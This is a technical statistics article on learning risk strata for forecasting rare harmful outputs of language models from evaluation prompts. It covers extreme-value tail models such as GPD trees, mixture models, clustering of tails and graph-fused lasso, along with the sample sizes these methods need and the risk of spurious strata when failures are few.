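| Leaf | Share of expensive floods | Shape | Scale | Observed mean cost | Mean cost under the GPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About a third | 0.91 | €0.11 million | €0.71 million | €1.4 million |
| 2 | About a third | 0.97 | €0.28 million | €1.3 million | €13 million |
| 3 | 3% | 0.24 | €1.4 million | €1.9 million | €1.9 million |
| 4 | 15% | 0.99 | €0.53 million | €3.9 million | €807 million |
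| 5 | 4% | 0.29 | €4.3 million | €6.1 million | €6.2 million |
| 6 | 9% | 1.00 | €9.2 million | €37 million | Infinite |

Leaf 6 contains floods that affected at least nine river-basin regions and threatened at least about 600,000 business premises. Four leaves have almost the same shape, between 0.91 and 1.00, and differ mainly in scale, by a factor of about 85 between leaves 1 and 6. The tree mostly sorted floods by how much property they threatened, which is useful but unsurprising.

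The two leaves with lighter tails are very small. Leaf 3 has 3% of 1,100 floods, or about 33, so its estimated shape of 0.24 has a standard error of about 0.22 by the usual large-sample formula, which is compatible with anything from a bounded tail to a shape of nearly 0.7. The shapes near 1 are about three standard errors away, but the algorithm searched for cuts that make the leaves differ, so ordinary standard errors overstate the evidence for a difference.

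Leaf 4 has about 165 floods, but its estimated shape is still too uncertain for a useful forecast of the mean. The fitted mean is over 200 times the observed one because the mean of a GPD grows without limit as the shape approaches 1. If the shape were 0.84, one standard error lower, and the scale stayed the same, the fitted mean would be about €3.4 million, close to the mean insurers observed.

### Choosing the features for prompts

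To use the method on prompts, a developer would replace the cost of a flood with the elicitation score and the flood's features with the prompt's features. The response variable can be a calculated risk instead of a measure of observed disasters. *Analyzing extreme multi-vehicle rear-end collision risks in adverse weather*, for example, fits GPD trees to a calculated collision risk for groups of three vehicles following one another in Norway.

 

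Raw embedding coordinates make poor features for a tree. A reader can't interpret a cut such as "coordinate 212 is above 0.03". A topic or style is also usually spread over many coordinates, and the tree cuts on one at a time, so it may need many cuts to isolate a single group. Many cuts leave few exceedances in each leaf, since three rounds of splitting already divide 103 exceedances into eight leaves of about 13 each.

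Embeddings also give the algorithm many more chances to find a spurious pattern. With 103 exceedances, 768 coordinates allow about 78,000 different cuts, while 20 yes/no tags allow 20. The true split in the rare-group example gains 4.5. By a rough large-sample approximation, a cut on an irrelevant feature gains at least that much about once in 370 tries. With 20 independent irrelevant tags, there is about a 5% chance that at least one reaches this gain. With 768 independent irrelevant coordinates, we would expect about two to reach it, even if the algorithm tried only one cut on each.

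Compressing the embedding first may not solve this. In a student thesis on GPD models, de Heer found that models using principal components, the directions along which the data vary most, overfitted heavily on real data. In the thesis's simulations, boosting, which adds up many small trees, was good at picking the features that affect the scale but no better than random at picking those that affect the shape. This is weak evidence, but it is consistent with each exceedance carrying little information about the shape. A developer with a few hundred exceedances could use one shape for all the leaves and split the tree only on differences in scale.

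It is better to use features that people can read. Examples are a prompt's length, its language, its topic tags, the number of earlier turns in the conversation, and whether it asks the model to play a role. Cluster membership can also be a feature, as long as the clusters come from the prompts alone. The tree then groups clusters with similar tails and separates those with different tails.

A feature with many categories needs an extra step, because there are 524,287 ways to divide even 20 clusters into two groups. Farkas and colleagues suggest first ordering the categories by their average or median response, which leaves only 19 cuts to try. The median is safer when the tail is heavy, because one extreme score can dominate an average. But when most clusters have only a few exceedances, the order is largely noise.

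### Groups that differ in their exceedance rate

Like clusters of failures, the tree excludes prompts below the threshold, so it doesn't give exceedance rates for its leaves. In the flood tree, the 9% for leaf 6 is the percentage of expensive floods that fall in that leaf, not the chance that a flood of that kind becomes expensive.

The simulation with the stepped shape shows how much information this discards. About 1.2% of observations in the group with the lightest tail exceed the common threshold, compared with 10% in the middle group and 19% in the group with the heaviest tail. In a sample of 1,000, the lightest group makes up a quarter of the data but supplies only about 3 of the 100 exceedances. Separating it from the rest raises the log-likelihood of the excesses by only about 1, while accounting for the difference in exceedance rates raises the log-likelihood of which observations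 exceed the threshold by about 20.

A developer can recover the rates by running all the prompts through the finished tree. But the tree may not have separated groups that differ only in their rates, which matters if the mix of prompts changes in deployment.

One remedy is to grow two trees. The first uses all the prompts to predict whether each one passes the threshold, and the second is a GPD tree fitted to the exceedances. Each prompt gets its rate from the first tree and its scale and shape from the second. A first tree with four leaves and a second with three define up to 12 strata but have only 10 parameters to estimate, compared with 36 if each stratum had its own rate, scale and shape.

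The alternative is one tree with a joint criterion. For a leaf with n prompts, of which k are exceedances, the rate is h = k/n and the leaf's score is

k log h + (n − k) log(1 − h) + Σ ℓ(y_i; σ, ξ)

In the rare-group example, the first two terms add about 8 to the gain of 4.5 from the excesses, so the tag is easier to find. One partition is also simpler to explain than two. However, every prompt provides evidence about the rate and only the exceedances provide evidence about the tail, so differences in rate will usually decide the first splits. The leaves may then become too small before the tree reaches a group with an ordinary rate and a heavy tail. With few exceedances, two trees are probably better, because one can use every prompt to split by rate and the other can use every exceedance to split by tail.

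### Extracting strata from a boosted model

Farkas and colleagues warn that regression trees can be unstable, since small changes in the data can change the splits. A common remedy is to combine many trees. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2022), in *EVIboost for the Estimation of Extreme Value Index under Heterogeneous Extremes*, start from a single Hill estimate for all the data, then repeatedly add a small tree that corrects part of the remaining error. For each exceedance y above a threshold u, the loss is

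log(y/u)/ξ(x) + log ξ(x)

where ξ(x) is the shape predicted from the features x. This is the negative log-likelihood of an exponential distribution with mean ξ(x), applied to log(y/u). Since log T is the elicitation score, running EVIboost on T would mean fitting exponential tails to the elicitation scores, with a scale that varies from prompt to prompt.

EVIboost includes two steps that would be useful for prompts. The first chooses the threshold u from the data. If the model is right, (y/u)^(−1/ξ(x)) is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for values y above the threshold, so the method tries many thresholds and keeps the one that makes the distribution closest to uniform. For the floods, Farkas and colleagues instead chose the threshold on practical grounds and checked that the results were not too sensitive to it.

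The second step checks whether a feature matters more than chance would explain. Trees can split on an irrelevant feature, which then appears important. Wang and colleagues add a shuffled copy of every feature to the data, which has the same values but no connection with the response. They refit the model several times with new shuffles and subtract the copy's average importance from the original's. Before defining strata, a developer could drop any prompt feature that is no more important than its shuffled copy.

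*Hill random forests with application to tornado insurance* (Robert, 2022) averages many randomised trees instead of adding corrections. Robert proves that the estimates converge to the true tail index when the index is a product of separate effects, one for each feature. A prompt style that is dangerous in only one language would break this condition.

Combining trees makes the estimates steadier but loses the strata, because the sum of 100 small trees can give nearly every prompt its own tail. Maillart and Robert (2023), in *Tail index partition-based rules extraction with application to tornado damage insurance*, address this directly. They assume that the tail index takes a finite number of values, each constant over one part of the feature space, and recover the parts in three steps:

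1. Fit a sum of many trees to the tail index. The measure of error is the Gamma deviance, which suits this task because the logarithm of a power-law exceedance, measured from the threshold, follows an exponential distribution, a special case of the gamma.
2. Merge regions of the feature space with similar predicted indices by hierarchical clustering, which joins groups step by step. Spatial constraints favour merging neighbouring regions.
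3. Fit a single tree that approximates the resulting partition, so that people can read the rules.

Maillart and Robert illustrate the method on simulated data and on property damage from tornado winds. For prompts, the final tree would provide the membership rule. It could be trained on far more data than a GPD tree, because the model from step 1 predicts a tail index for any prompt with known features, even an untested one. The extra prompts would help the final tree match the partition more closely, but they can't correct the partition, which still depends on the original exceedances.

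## How does clustering by tail behaviour work?

A tree splits the data on features that separate light tails from heavy ones. Statisticians also group data by the tails themselves, and use features later or not at all. A mixture model sorts individual exceedances into groups, each with its own GPD. Merging methods start with many small cells, such as embedding clusters, and join those with similar tails.

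### A mixture of tails

Suppose every exceedance comes from one of G hidden groups. Group g supplies a share π_g of the exceedances, and its excesses over the threshold follow a GPD with density h_g. An excess of y then has the density

f(y) = π_1 h_1(y) + … + π_G h_G(y)

If the group of each exceedance were known, a forecaster could simply fit one GPD per group. Expectation-maximization, the procedure that Domino uses for slices, replaces the missing labels with probabilities and alternates between two steps:

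1. **Expectation.** Compute the probability that exceedance i belongs to group g, which is r_ig = π_g h_g(y_i) / Σ_l π_l h_l(y_i).
2. **Maximization.** Set π_g to the average of r_ig over all exceedances, and choose the scale and shape of group g that maximise Σ_i r_ig log h_g(y_i). If the tails are exponential, the best scale is the average excess, weighted by r_ig.

*Modeling and estimating skewed and heavy-tailed populations via unsupervised mixture models* (2025) uses this procedure to fit a mixture of a lognormal distribution and a GPD. As with Domino, the result can depend on the starting values, so the usual precaution is to run the procedure from many starting points and keep the best fit.

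Several GPDs are harder to separate from one another than a lognormal is from a GPD, because their density curves look alike. A GPD with a positive shape parameter is a mixture of exponential distributions, so one heavy-tailed group and several light-tailed groups can fit the same exceedances almost equally well.

In the earlier example with one rare prompt in 1,000, an evaluation of 10,000 prompts gives about 103 exceedances above s = 2.3, of which 3 come from rare prompts. Even with the correct parameters, the expectation step gives an exceedance just above the threshold a 0.8% chance of coming from a rare prompt. That chance reaches 50% only at an excess of 3.2, and four in five rare exceedances lie below that. So even if the mixture has enough data to estimate the two tails reasonably well, it can still assign most of the rare prompts to the wrong group.

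### How many groups?

As with splits in a tree, extra groups never lower the likelihood, so choosing G requires a penalty. The usual criterion is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which is −2 times the log-likelihood plus the number of parameters times the logarithm of the sample size. The forecaster fits the model for several values of G and keeps the one with the lowest BIC.

For the 103 exceedances, a second exponential group adds two parameters, so BIC selects it only if the log-likelihood rises by at least 4.6. The true two-group model's log-likelihood is only about 1.2 higher on average than that of the best single exponential tail, so BIC would usually select one group. With 100,000 prompts, the expected gain is about 12 and the required gain is 6.9, so BIC would usually select two groups.

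A tag that identified the rare prompts raised the log-likelihood by 4.5 with the same 103 exceedances. The mixture has to infer the groups from the scores alone, so it needs much more data.

### Predicting the group from the prompt

The probabilities r_ig depend on the score y_i, which nobody has for a new prompt. A mixture fitted to scores alone therefore gives a description of the tail, not strata. The remedy is a gating model, which makes the shares depend on the prompt's features x:

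π_g(x) = exp(α_g · x) / Σ_l exp(α_l · x)

*Non-Normal Mixtures of Experts* (2015) uses this multinomial logistic form, with a vector of coefficients α_g for each group. According to *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018), any mixture with covariates (features) belongs to the mixture-of-experts family. In the general form, the features can change both the groups' shares and each group's distribution. *Introduction to finite mixtures* (2017) calls the special case in which they change only the shares a "gating-network" model. That case suits strata best, because each group then has one tail, whatever the features.

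The fitting is nearly the same, except that the expectation step uses π_g(x_i) in place of π_g, and the maximization step fits a logistic regression that predicts the probabilities r_ig from the features. For a new prompt, the forecaster uses π_g(x), which doesn't require a score.

Suppose a style tag appears on 80% of the rare exceedances and 2% of the common ones. An exceedance with the tag then has a 56% chance of being rare, compared with 0.6% for one without it. These chances apply only to prompts that pass the threshold, so a forecast also needs a model of the exceedance rate, as it did with the tree. With only three rare exceedances to learn from, a gate that used hundreds of embedding coordinates would overfit.

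Hydrologists have used a related model for rain, with location in place of the prompt's features. Carreau, Naveau and Neppel (2016), in *Characterization of homogeneous regions for regional peaks-over-threshold modeling*, split 332 rainfall stations in the French Mediterranean area into regions with estimated shapes from 0 to 0.3. Their 2017 paper, *Partitioning into hazard subregions for regional peaks-over-threshold modeling of heavy precipitation*, reports that their conditional mixture of GPDs did better than interpolation with a constant or smoothly varying shape. In tests on synthetic data, the method was not very sensitive to the number of subregions.

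*On Computationally-Scalable Spatio-Temporal Regression Clustering of Precipitation Threshold Excesses* (2021) avoids some of the assumptions of standard mixtures. It fits several local GPD models and a hidden process that switches between them over space and time, because excesses behave inconsistently when important covariates are systematically missing. The same could happen with prompts if the features left out the style that makes some of them dangerous.

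### The circular problem in merging cells

Merging needs no gate. If the cells are embedding clusters with a nearest-centre rule, any new prompt already belongs to a cell, and therefore to the group containing that cell. However, merging can never split a cell, so it cannot isolate a dangerous style that is spread evenly across topic clusters.

Merging cells by running k-means on estimates of each cell's shape creates what *Clustering Tails in High Dimension* (Chen, Oesting and Zhou, 2025) calls a "circular problem". Cells need pooling because each has too few extreme observations for a good estimate, yet the method uses those poor estimates to decide which cells to pool.

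Suppose half the cells have a heavy tail with shape 1, half have a lighter tail with shape 0.5, and each cell has 10 exceedances. The Hill estimator then has a standard error of about 0.32 in the heavy cells and 0.16 in the light ones. A cut-off of 0.75 on the estimated shape puts 22% of the heavy cells in the light group and 7% of the light cells in the heavy group.

The errors also exaggerate the difference between the groups. The estimated shapes average 1.09 in the heavy group and 0.50 in the other, a gap of 0.59, while the true shapes average 0.96 and 0.60, a gap of 0.36. Cells with overestimated shapes tend to enter the heavy group, and averaging within the group doesn't remove that bias.

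### Fitting and assigning together

One way to reduce the problem is to judge each cell by how well all its data fit a group's tail. Dupuis, Engelke and Trapin (2022), in *Modeling Panels of Extremes*, do this for data in which each of N individuals, such as weather stations, has T observations:

1. Choose the number of groups G and assign the individuals to groups at random.
2. Fit one extreme value model to all the data in each group.
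3. Move each individual to the group whose model gives its data the highest likelihood.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle.
5. Run the procedure for several values of G and keep the one with the lowest BIC.

Clustering by tail behaviour assigns each individual to a single group, whereas a mixture gives it a probability of belonging to each group. It uses the generalized extreme value distribution, which describes the most extreme value in a block of data, such as the lowest temperature of a year. The same algorithm would work with a GPD and exceedances. Dupuis and colleagues prove that the groups converge to the true ones when the number of individuals is fixed and the number of observations for each one grows without limit.

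They simulated 24 individuals in four equal groups, 100 times for each setting. The Rand index in the table is the share of pairs of individuals that are together in both the true and estimated groupings or apart in both.

| Observations per individual | Four groups found, independent data | Rand index, independent data | Four groups found, data with dependent extremes | Rand index, data with dependent extremes |
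|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% | 88% | 42% | 93% |
| 20 | 78% | 94% | 88% | 98% |
| 50 | 100% | 99% | 100% | 99% |

The Rand index assumes that the method already knows there are four groups. It would also be high even by chance, since two random groupings into four groups of six would agree on about 66% of pairs.

The simulated task was easier than finding groups that differ only in their tails, because the groups' typical maxima differed greatly while their shape parameters ranged only from 0.20 to 0.30. At average covariate values, the location parameters ranged from about 4.5 to 9.7 and the scales from about 0.9 to 1.8. The results therefore show that the method can separate groups with different typical maxima, but they provide little evidence about whether it can separate groups by shape.

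Dupuis and colleagues grouped 48 US industry portfolios by their worst daily losses in each of 69 years. Using BIC, they selected four groups, which had a log-likelihood of −4,065, compared with −4,200 for five standard industry sectors and −4,225 for a single group. This comparison is biased towards the learned groups because the algorithm chose them to raise the likelihood. BIC penalises the parameters of each group but not the assignment of the 48 portfolios to groups.

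For 127 weather stations in the US Midwest, pooling reduced the average standard error of the estimated effect of global warming by 28% to 39%, depending on the group. Those standard errors treat the groups as known, so they leave out uncertainty about which stations belong together.

### Keeping the uncertainty about membership

*Bayesian spatial clustering of extremal behaviour for hydrological variables* (Rohrbeck and Tawn, 2019) accounts for uncertainty about the clustering. Each cluster has one GPD and a central site, and every other site joins the cluster with the nearest centre. A simulation moves between possible clusterings. It can add a centre, remove one, shift one to a neighbouring site or change the GPD parameters. It accepts or rejects each move so that, over a long run, it visits each clustering in proportion to its probability given the data.

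The result is a large sample of plausible clusterings. The share of clusterings that put two sites together estimates the probability that the sites belong together. The number of clusters varies across the sample, so the user doesn't need to choose it.

In the first test, 20 sites had the same tail, with a scale of 2 and a shape of 0.1, and each site had 100 exceedances. The method gave a 98% probability to a single cluster. The 90% interval for the shape was 0.06 to 0.13, compared with −0.06 to 0.24 for one site on its own.

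Rohrbeck and Tawn then made the sites fully dependent, so that all sites had their largest values at the same time, their second largest at the same time, and so on. The pooled interval widened to between −0.05 and 0.28, about as wide as for a single site, because the twenty sites together gave no more information than one. Similarly, when a cell contains many prompts that reword a single request, its exceedance count overstates how much evidence it holds.

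A third test had three clusters with shapes of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 and scales of 2.0, 2.3 and 2.6. The best single clustering matched the true clusters exactly, although the 90% interval for the number of clusters ran from 2 to 7. Besides the tails, the method used how often neighbouring sites had extremes at the same time, and it allowed only clusters of adjacent sites.

The effect of ignoring uncertainty appears in their rainfall data from 343 Norwegian municipalities, which had about 40 exceedances each. For the town of Fredrikstad, they estimated the two-day rainfall that the town would exceed once in 100 years on average:

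| Method | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fredrikstad's data only | 87 mm | 68 to 143 mm |
| Pooled, with uncertain clusters | 82 mm | 73 to 101 mm |
| Pooled, with the clusters fixed | 80 mm | 71 to 86 mm |

Fixing the clusters reduces the upper limit from 101 to 86 mm, which is below the town's own best estimate. Rohrbeck and Tawn attribute this to a large cluster that smooths over real differences between its members. A developer who merged cells once and then treated the grouping as certain could be overconfident in the same way.

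The nearest-centre rule would work directly on embeddings and would assign new prompts to clusters without needing their scores. Information about simultaneous extremes has no clear counterpart for prompts, which don't share events such as storms. Without this information, the method found an average of 39 clusters in Norway instead of 33, and Rohrbeck and Tawn considered them less realistic.

### Peeling off the heaviest group

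Chen and colleagues avoid estimating a shape for each cell. Their algorithm compares each cell's high scores with the high scores of all cells together, then removes the cells with the heaviest tails and repeats. It needs heavy tails, so for prompts it would use the transformed score T = exp(ψ). With n observations in each cell, it works as follows:

1. Divide every observation in a cell by that cell's own reference value, its (k* + 1)th highest observation. This removes differences in scale.
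2. Pool the scaled observations of all the remaining cells. If there are m cells, take the (k × m)th highest as the threshold u, where k is much smaller than k*.
3. Choose a number β between 0 and 1 and round β × k down to a whole number b. Put a cell in the heaviest group if its (b + 1)th highest scaled observation is at least u.
4. Remove that group and repeat steps 2 and 3 until no cells remain.

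The method works because heavy-tailed cells supply nearly all of the highest pooled observations, so the threshold u is higher than light-tailed cells normally reach. Once the heavy-tailed cells are removed, u falls and the group with the next-heaviest tails can be identified.

Because log T = ψ, dividing T by its reference value is the same as subtracting the reference score from the elicitation score ψ, which is easy to do by hand. An invented example has four cells of 500 prompts, with k* = 50, k = 3 and β = 0.5. Each cell's reference is its 51st-highest score, and the rule uses the gap between that score and the cell's second-highest score.

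| Cell | Reference score | Six largest gaps above the reference |
|---|---|---|
| A | −2.6 | 7.9, 6.2, 5.4, 5.0, 4.4, 4.1 |
| B | −2.9 | 7.1, 6.6, 5.7, 4.9, 4.7, 4.3 |
| C | −1.6 | 2.3, 1.7, 1.4, 1.3, 1.1, 1.0 |
| D | −2.7 | 1.9, 1.5, 1.5, 1.2, 1.2, 1.1 |

- **Round 1.** With four cells, u is the 12th highest gap. The 12 highest are the six shown for A and the six shown for B, so u = 4.1. The second-highest gaps are 6.2 in A, 6.6 in B, 1.7 in C and 1.5 in D, so A and B form the heaviest group.
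- **Round 2.** With two cells left, u is the sixth highest gap among C and D, which is 1.4. The second-highest gaps of 1.7 and 1.5 both pass, so C and D form the other group, and the algorithm stops.

The forecaster can now estimate a shape for each group by averaging its cells' Hill estimates. The estimates from the five highest scores in each cell are 1.7 and 1.5 for A and B, and 0.56 and 0.36 for C and D. The group averages are about 1.6 and 0.46.

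Cell C has the highest reference score, so its prompts look riskier than A's at that level. The algorithm still puts C in the light group because subtracting the reference score removes differences in how often cells exceed a given score. Cells in the same group share a tail shape, but each cell needs its own exceedance rate in the forecast.

One wrongly scored prompt in D wouldn't change the result, because the rule ignores the highest gap, but two could. If D's two largest gaps were 5.8 and 4.6, u would be 4.4 and D would join the heavy group. With a larger β, the rule uses scores further down each cell's ranking, which protects against such errors but risks leaving out cells that belong to the group.

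Chen and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds the true groups with a probability that approaches 1 as the data grow, whatever the dependence between cells. The result requires all the shapes to be positive and the number of cells p to be small compared with (k*/k)^Δ, where Δ is the smallest relative drop in shape from one group to the next.

In simulations with 2,000 observations per variable and 500 repetitions, the algorithm put more variables in the right group than k-means applied to Hill estimates did, for every number and size of group tested. Averaging the estimates within the algorithm's groups greatly reduced the error in the estimated shapes, while averaging within the k-means groups did not. Accuracy fell when the shapes were too similar or when the shape of the lightest tail was close to zero.

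In practice, Chen and colleagues recommend k* = n₀^0.98, where n₀ is the smallest number of positive observations in any cell. With 2,000 positive observations, k* is about 1,718, so the reference value is among the lowest 15% of them, though the theory treats it as part of the tail. A prompt with an estimated elicitation probability of zero has T = 0, so it doesn't count towards n₀. One cell with few non-zero estimates would therefore make k* small for every cell and the groups harder to separate.

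In the paper's one application, the algorithm used daily losses against the dollar over 5,014 days to sort 21 currencies into groups of four, nine and eight. Hill estimates for single currencies mostly agreed with this order. The true groups are unknown, so the result is plausible but doesn't measure the method's accuracy.

### Penalising differences between neighbours

Yoshida, Momoki and Kawano (2026), in *Structural grouping of extreme value models via graph fused lasso*, use prior knowledge about which cells are likely to be similar. The user draws a graph with a link between each such pair. The method then fits a GPD to every cell by minimising

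−(log-likelihood of all cells) + λ Σ v_jk |ξ_j − ξ_k|

where the sum covers the linked pairs. The penalty charges for every difference in shape between linked cells. Because it uses absolute differences, it makes many of them exactly zero, and linked cells with equal shapes form a group. A larger λ merges more cells, and BIC chooses λ. Each cell keeps its own scale.

The weight v_jk is 1 when the separate estimates for two cells are close, and falls to 0 when they are far apart. This stops the method from forcing together cells that clearly differ, but it brings back part of the circular problem. If two cells have the same tail but few exceedances, noise can push their estimates so far apart that the penalty disappears.

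Yoshida and colleagues simulated 1,100 cells with 120 exceedances each. The shape fell from 0.3 to −0.2 in 11 blocks of 100 cells, and each cell was linked to its neighbours up to four places away. For many cells, the squared error was smaller than when each cell was fitted separately, though this was less likely near the boundaries between blocks. Only 100 of the 4,384 links joined cells with different shapes, so the graph was almost correct from the start. A graph that links requests with nearby embeddings would probably be worse, since rewording a request can change its risk by several orders of magnitude.

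Yoshida and colleagues also applied the method to rainfall at 996 Japanese sites with 116 exceedances each, linking sites that tended to have heavy rain on the same days. The method grouped 520 sites and left 476 on their own, including 293 that had no links. Grouping Fukuoka with 19 other sites raised its estimated shape parameter from −0.04 to 0.10 and its estimated once-in-50-years rainfall from 244 mm (95% interval 190 to 298) to 321 mm (293 to 350). The new rainfall estimate lies outside the old interval, so the neighbours' data largely outweighed the site's own. In Nagoya and Sendai the rainfall estimates fell, and the researchers warn that grouping may understate the risk there.

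### How large would an embedding cell have to be?

These four methods were tested on weather, rivers, share prices and currencies, but not on language models. A weather station has decades of records, but an embedding cell may have almost no extreme data. If 1,000 evaluation prompts are split equally into 50 cells and the threshold is at the top 10%, each cell has two prompts above the threshold on average. Two points can't determine both a scale and a shape, so nearly any two cells would seem to have similar tails.

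Yoshida and colleagues' theory gives a rough estimate of the number of exceedances needed. With n exceedances, the standard error of the estimated shape is about (1 + ξ)/√n. If the shape is known to be zero, the standard error of the log of the estimated scale is about 1/√n. The table gives the number of exceedances at which the true difference between two cells equals two standard errors.

| Difference between two cells | Exceedances in each cell | Prompts for 50 equal cells |
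|---|---|---|
| Scale of 0.5 or 2, both shapes known to be zero | 5 | 2,500 |
| Scale of 0.5 or 1, both shapes known to be zero | 17 | 8,500 |
| Shape of 0 or 0.5 | 52 | 26,000 |
| Shape of 0 or 0.2 | 244 | 122,000 |
| Shape of 0 or 0.1 | 884 | 442,000 |

These are minimums, because a difference of two standard errors would go unnoticed about half the time. Detecting it four times out of five takes roughly twice as many exceedances. The formulas are also unreliable for samples as small as 5.

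The condition for the peeling algorithm is stricter. With 100 cells and shapes of 2 and 0.5, Δ is 0.75, so k*/k must be far above 464. At the recommended k of 14, each cell would need far more than 6,500 observations in its tail. The condition is probably stricter than necessary, because the algorithm still beat k-means in the simulations with 45 to 75 variables, where (k*/k)^Δ was only about 12.

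The table suggests merging cells by scale and using one shape for all of them. For T, this means grouping cells by tail index, so the peeling algorithm would still apply. There also shouldn't be too many cells. Splitting 10,000 prompts into 500 clusters of 20 rules out some comparisons that ten clusters of 1,000 can support, though larger clusters are more likely to mix safe and dangerous prompts.

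A developer can also collect more data from each cell. The nearest-centre rule needs no scores, so the developer can use it to sort a large sample of past traffic and then test equal numbers of prompts from every cell. This helps most with rare cells. Prompts from the rare group in the earlier example pass the threshold of s = 2.3 about 32% of the time, so five exceedances need about 16 of them. A random evaluation would need about 16,000 prompts to include that many, but about 16 would be enough from a cell that contained only this group. After equal sampling, the forecast has to weight each cell by its share of traffic.

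The chemical and biological tests by Jones and colleagues come closest to providing the data these methods need. Each of the 19 substances had 100,000 prompts, so a threshold at the top 1% would give 1,000 exceedances per substance. That would be enough to compare shapes that differ by 0.1, provided the prompts were not near-copies. But clustering would group substances that a person had already listed, and wouldn't reveal an unknown kind of dangerous prompt within any of them.

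## How easily do few failures produce false strata?

Every method for learning strata looks for places where failures or high scores bunch together. Random failures also bunch together, so an algorithm that learns from few failures can find a group that looks many times more dangerous than the rest even when no group is.

### Twenty failures scattered at random

Suppose an evaluation has 10,000 prompts in 200 embedding clusters of 50, and the model fails on 20 prompts, or 0.2%. Suppose also that every prompt was equally likely to fail, so no cluster is really more dangerous than another. The chance that the failures land in 20 different clusters is

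(9,950/9,999) × (9,900/9,998) × … × (9,050/9,981) ≈ 0.38

because each new failure has to miss every cluster that already has one. So about 62% of the time, at least one cluster has two or more failures. Its failure rate is then at least 4%, which is 20 times the overall rate. The chance that some cluster has three or more failures, or 30 times the overall rate, is a little under 3%.

If the developer had named one cluster before the test, the chance of seeing two or more failures in it would be about 1 in 230. The false alarm comes from looking at 200 clusters and noticing the worst one. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, gives a similar calculation in which 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, have a 64% chance of producing at least one.

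Smaller clusters make the problem worse. The table uses the same 20 random failures among 10,000 prompts.

| Cluster size | Number of clusters | Failures needed for 20 times the overall rate | Chance that some cluster has them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1 | Certain |
| 50 | 200 | 2 | 62% |
| 200 | 50 | 8 | Less than 1 in a million |

Gelman and Price (1999), in *All Maps of Parameter Estimates Are Misleading*, describe the same effect in maps of US cancer deaths, where almost all the counties with very high rates have small populations. They analysed it with a model based on radon measurements in 274 counties, with 1 to 261 measured homes each. If a map highlights the 10% of counties with the highest averages, their formula gives a county with one measured home a 20% chance of being highlighted, compared with 7% for a county with 261, even though both are equally likely to have high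 radon levels in the model.

### Why the selected group looks worse than it is

Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, explain that the observed performance of the best-looking candidate tends to be too high, which makes its ordinary confidence interval invalid. *Valuing Winners* (2026) measures the gap between the selected candidate's estimate and its true value. In the random example, a cluster with two failures has an estimated rate of 4% and a true rate of 0.2%, so its apparent excess risk comes entirely from chance.

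The bias remains when the selected group really is dangerous. Suppose one of the 200 clusters has a true failure rate of 1%, five times that of the others, and the developer keeps any cluster with at least two failures. The dangerous cluster passes only 9% of the time, and when it does, its observed failure rate averages 4.3%, about four times its true rate. The other 199 clusters together produce about ten false discoveries for every time the dangerous one passes. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* notes that estimates of selected effects still tend to be too large after correcting for the number of tests.

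The same thing happens with tails. Suppose 50 clusters have identical exponential tails and five exceedances each. The cluster with the largest average excess will typically seem to have about 2.2 times the true scale. If the true scale is 0.5, the forecaster will overestimate that cluster's chance of an excess above 6 by a factor of about 700. This error raises the forecast for all prompts about 15-fold, even though the cluster is only one of 50 equal strata. Underestimates in other clusters can't cancel it, because their true contribution was already tiny.

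In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 questions about long documents and compared its error rates on questions with and without various yes/no properties, such as whether the document has many words. On one part of the data, 20 of 34 properties showed a difference of at least 10 percentage points. Only one of these differences was larger than shuffled labels would usually produce. That difference shrank from 36 points to 5 on the rest of the data. Repantis and colleagues point out that this is consistent with selection bias but doesn't prove that the true difference is zero.

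They also ran SliceLine, an algorithm that searches combinations of properties for high error rates. It found a group with a 93% error rate, compared with 51% overall. None of the properties they tested individually on this benchmark passed their checks, so a 93% error rate from such a search is weak evidence of a real slice. Most slices of a small sample contain few examples, and *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) warns that many apparent problems are then likely due to chance.

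### Many analyses of the same failures

The 62% in the example applies to a single clustering. A developer might try three embedding models, four cluster counts and three failure thresholds, which makes 36 analyses. If each analysis independently had the same chance, under 3%, of producing a cluster with three failures, the chance that at least one did would be about 60%. The analyses share most of their data, so the real chance is somewhere between these two figures.

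The clusters can change a lot with the analysis settings. *Much of Geospatial Web Search Is Beyond Traditional GIS* (2026) compares UMAP and HDBSCAN settings on search queries. Two settings with similar quality scores averaged 108 and 75 clusters over six random seeds. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) tests 980 combinations of HDBSCAN settings on language model outputs for each of 12 topics. The number of clusters varies with the settings, but nearly all combinations produce several.

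Rerunning a clustering method can move prompts between clusters even when the settings are the same. *TriTopic* (2026) reports that standard topic-clustering software often reaches an adjusted Rand index of only about 0.72 between runs, where 1 means identical groupings and about 0 means chance agreement. *TriTopic* proposes a competing method, so this figure may not be typical.

Trying several settings is harmless if the developer chooses between them without looking at the failures, but not if the developer keeps the version with the clearest dangerous group. *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* (2024) describes how this kind of selective reporting increases false positives and exaggerates effects. A developer may do this unintentionally by stopping once a cluster appears that makes sense, and a language model that labels clusters can find a plausible theme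 in almost any two failures.

### Differences in shape

False differences in tail shape are especially easy to produce. Luca Zhou tested this on language models in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*. Zhou had four open models (3 to 12 billion parameters) each continue 30,000 text openings from the public collection RealToxicityPrompts, and used the classifier Detoxify to score the toxicity of each continuation from 0 to 1. Zhou asked whether models with similar average toxicity, both overall and in the worst tenth of continuations, could have tails of different shapes. Zhou compared models, but comparing two strata raises the same estimation problem.

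With n exceedances in each of two groups, the standard error of the difference in shape is √2 times the (1 + ξ)/√n for a single group. The number of exceedances that each group needs to detect a true difference of Δ is therefore

n ≥ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + ξ)² / Δ²

where ξ is the average of the two shapes. The 1.96 limits false positives to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For shapes near zero, a difference of 0.10 requires about 1,570 exceedances per group. With the threshold at the top 5%, that is about 31,400 prompts per group.

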